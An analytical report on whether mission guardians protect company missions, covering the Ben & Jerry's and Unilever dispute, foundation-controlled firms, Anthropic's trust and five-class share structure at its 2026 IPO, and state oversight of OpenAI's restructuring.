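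## Do boards that investors cannot dismiss protect a mission?

Investors have little reason to prevent harm that their company doesn't pay for. A developer worried about this can give some decisions to mission guardians, people whom investors did not appoint and usually cannot dismiss. Most critics expect guardians to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter, relying mainly on evidence from an ice cream company, argue that guardians may instead do more damage than they prevent.

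### Too little or too much

Weiss and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argue in different ways that the people who supply a company's money and skills can wear down its commitment to safety. Fried and Reiter quote the law scholars Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who write that public-interest directors at companies like OpenAI usually lack financial leverage or shareholders' backing, so their influence is "largely symbolic."

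Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but think they may also do too much. No share price measures benefits to humanity, so a company can't pay guardians for doing their job well. Guardians who answer to nobody may take a stand that costs investors a great deal and sets back the mission. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble," and the danger of it "Ben & Jerry's risk."

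They know of only three companies where guardians could overrule investors to protect a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. They say two of these companies ran into "double trouble", Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and OpenAI in 2023. The third, Anthropic, has a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large enough majority of stockholders remove the guardians or take away their powers.

### Ben & Jerry's contract with Unilever

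Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They sold shares to the public in 1984 but kept control through a special class of stock. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business.

The sale contract divided power between Unilever and an independent board. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances, operations and anything the contract did not assign to the board. The board was responsible for the company's social mission, its brand and its charitable giving. Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove an independent director.

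The board could block a license or other use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. But it had no staff of its own to carry out its decisions, because the employees all reported, directly or through their managers, to the chief executive Unilever had chosen.

The two sides settled their disputes in private for about 20 years, almost twice as long as WhatsApp's ban on advertising lasted under Facebook. The directors sometimes considered suing during that time. The board says that in 2008 it stopped the chief executive from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

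### The dispute over sales in Israel

In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream there under license since the late 1980s. That October the company changed his license to cover only the State of Israel, but Zinger kept selling in the settlements. He had little choice, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers based on their location.

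On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement also said that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement." The chief executive had added this against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that the statement did not represent its position.

At least half a dozen US states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million worth. Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys into struggling companies and presses for changes, urged Unilever's chief executive to reverse the decision. He joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

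The decision hurt Unilever, but it's hard to say how much. Fried and Reiter write that a fall in the share price wiped out almost $10 billion. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever reported disappointing results around the same time, and the headline of the news story Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned, citing a Reuters story whose headline links his departure to Peltz's arrival and a "GSK debacle," Unilever's failed bid for a drug company's consumer business.

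Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end these sales, but Zinger no longer needed a license that they could refuse to renew.

The board sued Unilever the next month and settled in December, so no court finally decided whether the transfer broke the 2000 contract. Unilever promised $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or helping them in other ways.

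Fried and Reiter count these promises as a cost to Unilever, but the directors could count them as a gain for the mission as they understood it, so "the opposite of their mission" is a little too strong. The directors still had trouble collecting the money. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable.

Unilever's settlement with Zinger resembles an investor override because the directors had stated their preference before the conflict, and Unilever used its control as owner to reverse a decision about where the company would sell. However, the preference was political and did not concern safety or openness.

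### How the directors lost their seats

The directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking payments and censoring statements about Gaza, and later of suppressing criticism of President Trump and ousting a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. Greenfield quit in protest in September 2025.

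That December, Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands into a new public company, Magnum, and kept a stake of just under 20%. As the companies separated, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and the other two were linked to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum said its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement," ARY News reported.

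On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He held that the 2000 contract did not let the independent directors sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, even over who sat on the board. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments.

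Castel acknowledged that the contract's grants of authority to the board were "in tension" with its limits on the directors' power to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The contract entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order if Unilever broke its terms. But if the directors can't seek that order for the company, the decision may rest with managers the owner appoints, who are unlikely to sue their employer.

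Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. Their experience includes civil rights, economic equity and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). The company may therefore continue to support some of the same causes. But the old directors, who had chosen their own successors, did not choose these three.

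Cohen says the company added the new directors improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). The company also plans to replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity to which it used to give about $5 million a year. Without that money, the foundation expects to suspend operations on December 31, 2026 unless it wins in court (Vermont Business Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026).

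In September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of breaching her fiduciary duties by fostering a toxic culture and channeling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she founded. Her lawyer said this was part of a campaign to intimidate her for supporting Palestinian rights, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is separately suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation.

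### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

The chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk seem to show that investors can work with guardians who don't answer to them. A trust controls Hershey and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, yet both companies have public investors.

The Hershey Trust holds roughly 80% of Hershey's votes and uses its income to support a school. Its trustees have a duty to keep that money coming, and according to Fried and Reiter they would violate it by appointing directors who gave up profit for another cause. Other shareholders also want profit, so they have little to fear from the mission, though they may disagree with the trustees about how to run the company. Fried and Reiter cite a 2008 study by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, which found that the trust's control imposed agency costs, the losses that arise when people in charge follow their own preferences.

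The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the company's directors. The foundation's stated purposes are to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, to fund medical research, to support diabetes work in Danish hospitals, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. It can probably provide that stability simply by keeping control, which deters takeover bids, but it needs the company's profits to pay for the other three.

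Foundations control many other successful Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen examined such companies in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), and Fried and Reiter think their own analysis of Novo Nordisk could apply to most of them. A foundation that won't sell also protects a company from the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales describe, in which a bidder buys a company to drop a costly policy. But a foundation that depends on dividends may not want the company to adopt such a policy.

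In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg distinguish nonprofits that control a company to earn income from those that do so to make the company itself serve a social purpose. They conclude that the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns its company "primarily for profit," and that the company maximizes its cash flow much as its competitors do. Fried and Reiter likewise classify Hershey as a source of income, but say that OpenAI's nonprofit controls its company for a social purpose.

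In the earlier example, releasing a model early added 10 to a developer's profit and did 30 of harm to outsiders. If the developer paid out all its profit, a foundation with 26% of the shares, like OpenAI's, would receive an extra 2.6 for its charities. Trustees with a duty like Hershey's would have good reason to take the money, but OpenAI's directors should refuse it, because the company's charter tells them to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. The financial success of Hershey or Novo Nordisk can't show whether OpenAI's directors would refuse, because making chocolate or insulin rarely forces a foundation to choose between its mission and its income.

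The directors of OpenAI's Foundation aren't completely free of this temptation either. Fried and Reiter note that the more the company earns, the more the directors can give to causes they favor.

### Did the guardians have too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter's warning rests on very few cases. If only half of all such arrangements ended badly, two chosen at random would both end badly a quarter of the time. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians whom investors can't remove will always fail, and they say they don't know whether society is better off with such guardians at OpenAI. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

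It isn't obvious that Ben & Jerry's directors strayed from their mission. Fried and Reiter argue that they did, because the contract's 11 priorities concerned matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and ingredients, and the charter called the mission "nonpartisan." But the same charter passage commits the company to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities," so both sides could find support in it. OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity is even broader, and future guardians could interpret it in ways its founders never intended.

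There is another way to explain the two failures. Both boards had enough authority to start a fight but not enough to win it.

| Company | What the guardians controlled | What they lacked | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, 2021–22 | Social mission and brand | Control of staff, money and the chief executive | Unilever made the sales permanent |
| OpenAI, 2023 | The whole company, on paper | Staff support and an independent source of computing power | Altman returned and most of the directors left |

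The missions suffered because others could undo the guardians' decisions. If Ben & Jerry's board had held the trademark, Unilever could not have given part of it to Zinger. Investors might have lost even more, but the directors would have achieved what they wanted. On this reading, a kill switch protects investors and further weakens the guardians.

Fried and Reiter accept part of this. They suggest that Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. They also consider whether Magnum's removal of the directors shows that the owner could dismiss them all along. They answer that the legality of the removal is disputed, and that everyone, including Unilever, treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. Castel has since narrowed the directors' case but left the dispute over the eligibility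 rules open.

They argue that the OpenAI directors' motives don't matter, because the attempt to fire Altman put investors at risk and backfired. They doubt that directors appointed by people with money at stake would have caused such a crisis. That is probably right, but such directors might also have kept a chief executive whose account of safety reviews they could not trust.

The claim that OpenAI's directors set back their mission is also weaker than it looks. The directors said they acted mainly because of concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Fried and Reiter themselves say personal relations may have played a part, citing Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), which describes tensions between Altman and other directors. Fried and Reiter count the later departures of Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati as evidence that OpenAI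 may have become less safe. But OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, and researchers who leave can still do that elsewhere.

Fried and Reiter's forecast for OpenAI over the next few years is close to that of the critics they wanted to correct. They expect its guardians to avoid another confrontation, partly because rivals have caught up and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. But Fried told Gioino that a governance arrangement "has to work for the long term," and he and Reiter think the danger of guardians doing too much will grow over decades, as new people take over and politics change. In 2000, for example, nobody expected Ben & Jerry's board to fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

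They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies can do the public much good, since competitors without guardians will do any profitable work the others refuse. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Gioino reports that Sutskever and Murati each founded an AI company after leaving OpenAI, and that neither gave it guardians. The crisis of 2023 may have discouraged them, or their investors may not have accepted guardians.

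## Can Anthropic's trust and founders hold off its shareholders?

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the buyers got almost no say over the company. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors, and seven co-founders control nearly everything else that stockholders vote on. Outside investors therefore have few legal ways to change a safety policy, and the founders have so much power that, as far as outsiders can tell, they have made the hard decisions themselves.

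### A trust that gained power in stages

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against its mission, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In most such companies, stockholders choose the directors who make that judgment. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to change who chooses its directors.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Its trustees pursue a goal, Anthropic's mission, rather than managing money for particular people as most trustees do. Up to five trustees can serve at once, for any number of one-year terms, and they choose their own successors. They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but get no shares, so a higher share price doesn't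 make them richer.

The trust holds Class T stock, which has no claim on profits and exists to elect directors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising targets, so raising money could make investors lose control of the board sooner.

By 2026 the trust could elect four of the board's seven directors, but it has seldom had all four in place. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan in the trust's seats, with the fourth empty since Jay Kreps left in May. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so on this count the trust's directors outnumbered the others for little more than a month. In early October each side had three directors, and Dario Amodei, the chief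 executive, could break a tie.

The trustees also get advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But Anthropic's stock-market filing expressly denies them authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

Suppose managers want to release a model after two months of testing and the trustees think it needs six. The trustees can't order a delay, but they can advise one or replace their directors with people who will vote for it. If the chief executive still refuses, the board can dismiss him. The trust's power is therefore slow and rather blunt, and it depends on the trustees learning about the problem in time.

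### The original kill switch

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and let stockholders end it without the trustees' consent, but the majority they needed rose as the trust gained board seats.

Longterm Wiki, quoting an earlier version of the charter, describes two routes that applied from November 2025. One depended on the holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The other required 85% of the company's voting power, so any group with more than 15% could block it.

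*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Trustees might indeed avoid a fight if they knew that stockholders could remove their powers. But the 85% needed to do that is hard to reach when the owners include rival technology companies, venture funds and employees, so the threat is weak.

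By October 2026, loops could find no provision in the charter that let stockholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. He presumed that the unpublished trust agreement still contained such an override, and he asked Anthropic to publish that agreement along with a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust could appoint.

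### Five classes of stock

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it offers shares to the American public. The filing replaced the earlier arrangement with one that divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
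| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class F was the main addition. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that Anthropic wanted to help protect its leaders from outside shareholders, and that these leaders had never had extra votes. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, a little under 2% of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that without special stock, the founders' combined stake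 would give them only limited influence once the company had public shareholders.

Nearly half of the technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 (15 of 31) had more than one class of stock, according to data cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's structure is unusual because the founders don't also control the board. They dominate the general vote, which fills three of the seven seats, and the trust fills the other four.

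The trust's four seats make up a majority of the board, but filling one of them requires additional approval, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The trustees therefore can't fill a majority entirely by themselves.

### Counting the votes

Class A shareholders together hold 49.9% of the general vote, so an investor who buys a tenth of all Class A shares gets 4.99%. Selling more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%. Business partners' Class N shares generally become Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but they then split the same 49.9% with the other Class A shares.

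This blocks the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales describe. A bidder who wanted to drop a costly safety policy could buy every Class A share and still lose every general vote. The filing warns Class A holders that they generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote."

Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the founders vote their special share as a group, and any four of the seven can decide how. The seven are Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not in the group.

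If the founders can't reach a majority, their 50.1% of the vote is split in proportion to the Class A votes. The investor with a tenth of Class A then gains a tenth of the founders' share, or 5.01%, which raises the investor's total from 4.99% to 10%.

| Situation | Investor with a tenth of Class A | All other Class A holders | Founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most founders agree | 4.99% | 44.91% | 50.1%, as one block |
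| Founders can't agree | 10%, in effect | 90%, in effect | Follows Class A |
| Founders' share has lapsed | 10% | 90% | None |

The table assumes that every Class A holder votes. The founders also have some influence in the last two situations, because their ordinary shares are part of Class A.

The founders' share of the vote lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If only three are left, any two of them are a majority and can cast 50.1% of the vote.

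Anthropic's founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their stock in the company, but Lichtenberg notes that even a founder who gave away 98% would still have a say over the special share. A founder with less money at stake has less to gain from a reckless release, but also less to lose if the company does badly for any other reason.

Once the special share lapses, Class A holders will control the general vote, but they won't be able to take over quickly. Directors will be split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust will still elect a majority. If someone with no commitment to the mission gets hold of the Class T share, directors will still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But as the earlier cases showed, a duty to balance interests is much weaker than the power to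 choose the directors.

### Who can overrule the trust now

The new structure changes who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can do so if the employees join them. Four of the seven founders must agree. Employees vote through their Class E stock, and the larger the majority required of them, the more secure the trust is.

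Public shareholders alone can't take away the trustees' powers. Fried and Reiter's warning about guardians whom investors can't dismiss therefore applies more to Anthropic now than it did under the old rules.

But the people who can overrule the trust have a lot of money at stake. At the price Anthropic set in November, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion after the promised donations. Many employees own shares too. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such people "superstakeholders" and warns about them.

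In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit to reverse the dismissal of their chief executive. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei at Anthropic, founders and employees who opposed the decision could try to weaken the trust's powers through a vote. The trust is exposed to the same group that defeated OpenAI's old board, though it may look stronger than that board because investors can't change its powers.

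Founders and employees may not always side with profit. The founders started Anthropic with a commitment to safety, which drew many of their staff. A vote against the trust might even follow a dispute in which the trustees were the less cautious side. The structure protects the founders' judgment from investors, so its value for safety depends heavily on how good that judgment is.

### The shares are sold

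Anthropic amended its filing at least twice. On November 10, it proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each. Trading began the next day, and the sale closed on November 20. The final prospectus kept the trust's four seats and the founders' 50.1%.

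The price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion. Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit status. They may have done so, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for with normal voting rights. In October, Reuters had cited an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Still, investors bought more shares than Anthropic first planned to offer, at a price above its range.

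Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting stock to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA. After these sales, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, but neither had general voting rights.

Some of these investors are also suppliers, and their contracts give them other leverage. Zinner reports that these contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent on equipment. He found no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to press Anthropic on anything. If one did, neither the founders' special share nor the trust's four seats would help, because the supplier wouldn't need a vote.

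The listing also made it easier for public shareholders to sue over how the directors balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public benefit. They now need a stake of $2 million to sue, down from about $22 billion at the new valuation. The directors would probably win, but they might still have to explain their reasoning in court.

### What the filing tells investors about profit and pace

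In its filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and tells investors that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the mission. Mowshowitz reads this as an admission that Anthropic doesn't fully maximize profits. He also thinks the company plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look as much like a normal business as possible.

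These warnings make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic hid the possibility of lower profits. They don't commit the company to any particular sacrifice, and they wouldn't help a shareholder who wanted it to slow down.

Anthropic's position on slowing down is conditional. Mowshowitz reports that it will accept outside evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals do, but wants the other measures for pacing AI development to apply across the industry. Meanwhile, its business plan relies on "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI. The filing says Anthropic will lose to competitors if it doesn't achieve this.

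Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the sale, and Zinner reports that the sale added about $117 billion, for a total of about $248 billion. Its contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 30, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. If Anthropic chose to wait, it could make payments of that size for about three and a half years even with no revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs.

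Anthropic would still earn revenue from its existing models if it delayed the next one. They brought in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the company could survive a pause of several months without asking investors for anything. A pause of several years would be harder to survive, because Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion and it needs enormous growth to meet them. It also orders computing capacity long before it needs it, and each new order makes a long pause more expensive.

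### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic faced a conflict between money and its stated principles well before it went public. In July 2025, Wired reported that Dario Amodei had told staff in a message that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He said this would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about it. But he thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without the region's capital, and he didn't believe a business could run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

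Two months later, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was among the investors.

Amodei had wanted to avoid giving these governments control over AI. He had opposed large data centers in the region, but he saw a purely financial stake as different. He also saw the danger Weiss describes in staged financing, and proposed to refuse if investors asked for more than a financial return.

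This was a compromise that management made for the sake of money. There is no public sign that the trustees approved or resisted it. It was not an investor override, because the investors had no rights over Anthropic before they invested, and nobody has shown that their money changed how Anthropic tested or released a model.

### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic made a stricter promise in its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. The company would pause, whatever its competitors were doing, if a model's abilities reached a dangerous level before Anthropic had adequate safeguards.

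In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. The new version separated the precautions Anthropic would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promised a delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told the magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone if it stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

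A serious argument for this is that a developer stopping alone gives up its influence over the field, and if its rivals are less careful, the world may end up no safer. But the same argument could have been made in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Such a promise is supposed to matter when competition intensifies and keeping it becomes harder, as had happened since then.

No known funding condition required the change, so the evidence doesn't support blaming investors. Kaplan attributes the change to competition, which fits the facts better than pressure from the Pentagon. In *The Filing*, thesythesis.ai argues that the Pentagon had compromised Anthropic's mission before Wall Street could. The timing fits, since the change came in the same week that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon peaked. But Anthropic gave no ground in that dispute, so it would be odd for it to weaken an unrelated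 policy to please the same officials.

Under the policy's own rules, the board could approve this change, the largest retreat from a safety commitment in the company's history, only after consulting the trustees. By loops' account of who chose which directors, the trust's appointees were not yet a majority, because Narasimhan hadn't joined. No objection from the trustees became public, and the change went ahead. They may have agreed with Kaplan, or they may have objected privately and lost.

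### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave up some sales by limiting access to a new model, Mythos, which was so good at finding software flaws that the company feared what attackers would do with it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model by invitation to about 40 organizations, which could use it only for defensive work, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic wanted them to be able to repair important systems before others had similar tools.

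Anthropic held the model back even though it was already rumored to be planning a stock-market listing and had strong reason to show investors how fast it could grow. This is good evidence that investors weren't dictating releases.

But Anthropic sacrificed less than it might seem. The participants included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, which are valuable customers, and Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors. Describing a model as too dangerous for general release also advertises how capable it is. And if attackers had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks, the lawsuits and lost customers might have cost Anthropic far more than the delay did, so even a board interested only in profit could have made the same choice.

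Anthropic announced the restrictions as its own decision, and there is no public evidence that the trust asked for them. The trustees can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, as thesythesis.ai notes, but they don't approve individual releases.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic lost more by refusing to loosen its restrictions on military use. Under a contract worth up to $200 million, it had let the Pentagon use its Claude models for anything except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

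Amodei refused in late February. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws. Anthropic challenged him in court, and Axios described the dispute as unresolved in June.

Anthropic could afford to lose the $200 million contract, which was little more than 1% of what the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. The greater threat was that other companies doing business with the Pentagon would have to stop using Claude, which would have hurt Anthropic's sales to businesses, its main market.

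Reuters reported in March that some Anthropic investors were pushing to calm the dispute with the Pentagon. This was weaker pressure than a demand to accept the Pentagon's terms, and a shareholder could reasonably want a calmer dispute while supporting both restrictions. None of these investors had a known right to force a settlement, and Anthropic kept its restrictions in place.

This is the clearest case of Anthropic holding out when safety cost money and investors were uneasy. It happened eight months before the founders got their special share, when they had ordinary voting rights, so the new structure can't explain the refusal. It could still make a similar refusal easier for less determined leaders.

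The trust's role is again hard to see. Amodei announced the refusal in his own name and negotiated for the company. Directors elected by the trust presumably supported him, or at least didn't stop him. But nothing in the public record suggests the trustees would have stopped him if he had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Critics of Anthropic disagree about what is wrong with its governance. The concern in Popular AI is how few people will decide what Claude may do and who may use it. Mowshowitz instead calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body."

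The trustees' backgrounds give him some support. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organization. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The fifth seat was empty at the time of the filing. The trustees may be very good at judging risk and resisting pressure, but none made a career in AI safety, so they will have to rely on others to tell them when a model's tests are inadequate. OpenAI's directors got into difficulty by relying on others in this way.

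Anthropic has also put an insider, its president Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires that committee to be independent, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. The committee also gets advance notice when the trustees choose a new trustee. The safety and risk committee, by contrast, consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom works for the company.

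*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers who or what could make Anthropic postpone its next training run. It rules out the company's own scaling policy, its customers, the partners financing its computing power and its public shareholders, leaving only the trust. It dismisses customers too quickly, since they might leave after a serious accident. The paper is right that the trust is the only one of the five set up for this purpose, but the trustees would have to act through directors who have never publicly opposed management.

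The broadest attack came on November 18, the day Anthropic set its share price. In a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision to drop the unilateral pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers want AI development to go faster, so they can't all have wanted the same thing from Anthropic.

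The main charge is hard to deny, because Anthropic's own filing describes self-improving AI as essential to its business. Anthropic responds that somebody will build it, and that a careful developer at the frontier can influence both its rivals and the law. In the filing, the company also argues that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," and that flexible rules will let it adapt.

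Amodei went further in an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for laws that would let the government block dangerous training and would require developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A company that cared only about its shareholders would be unlikely to ask for such laws, although a rule that also slows its competitors hurts it much less than slowing down alone.

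Anthropic has enough cash to adopt a 90-day wait by itself, but waiting would risk its position in the race. Amodei and his critics disagree about how much that position benefits anyone outside the company. The trust has the formal power to side with the critics by electing directors who favor waiting. It would then keep that power only if the founders and employees were willing to let it.

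## Can public authorities hold a company to its safety promises?

Anthropic's founders and employees can vote together to weaken its Long-Term Benefit Trust without outside approval. OpenAI has less freedom to change its safeguards, because in October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made several of them conditions of its restructuring. In November 2026 California went further and sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, though it relied on laws that apply to any business.

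### Why the states had power over OpenAI

A charity has no owners to sue its directors when they stray from its purpose, so the law gives that job to a public official. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even if the charity is incorporated in Delaware.

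Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, its nonprofit would have given up control of the business, arguably its most important asset, in exchange for shares. In the open letter Not For Private Gain (2025), legal experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees warned that the states would lose their power to enforce OpenAI's mission, while shareholders who wanted more profit could sue. They urged the attorneys general to make OpenAI explain how the change would serve its mission, and to stop the change.

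OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The letter may have helped, but its signatories had no power to sue, and Delaware attributes the change to pressure from its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and spent more than a year on the review. SoftBank's funding deadline also gave both the states and Microsoft leverage.

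The campaigners called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but weaker than the structure it replaced. The table summarizes the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Only its own shares | Choice of directors, safety decisions |
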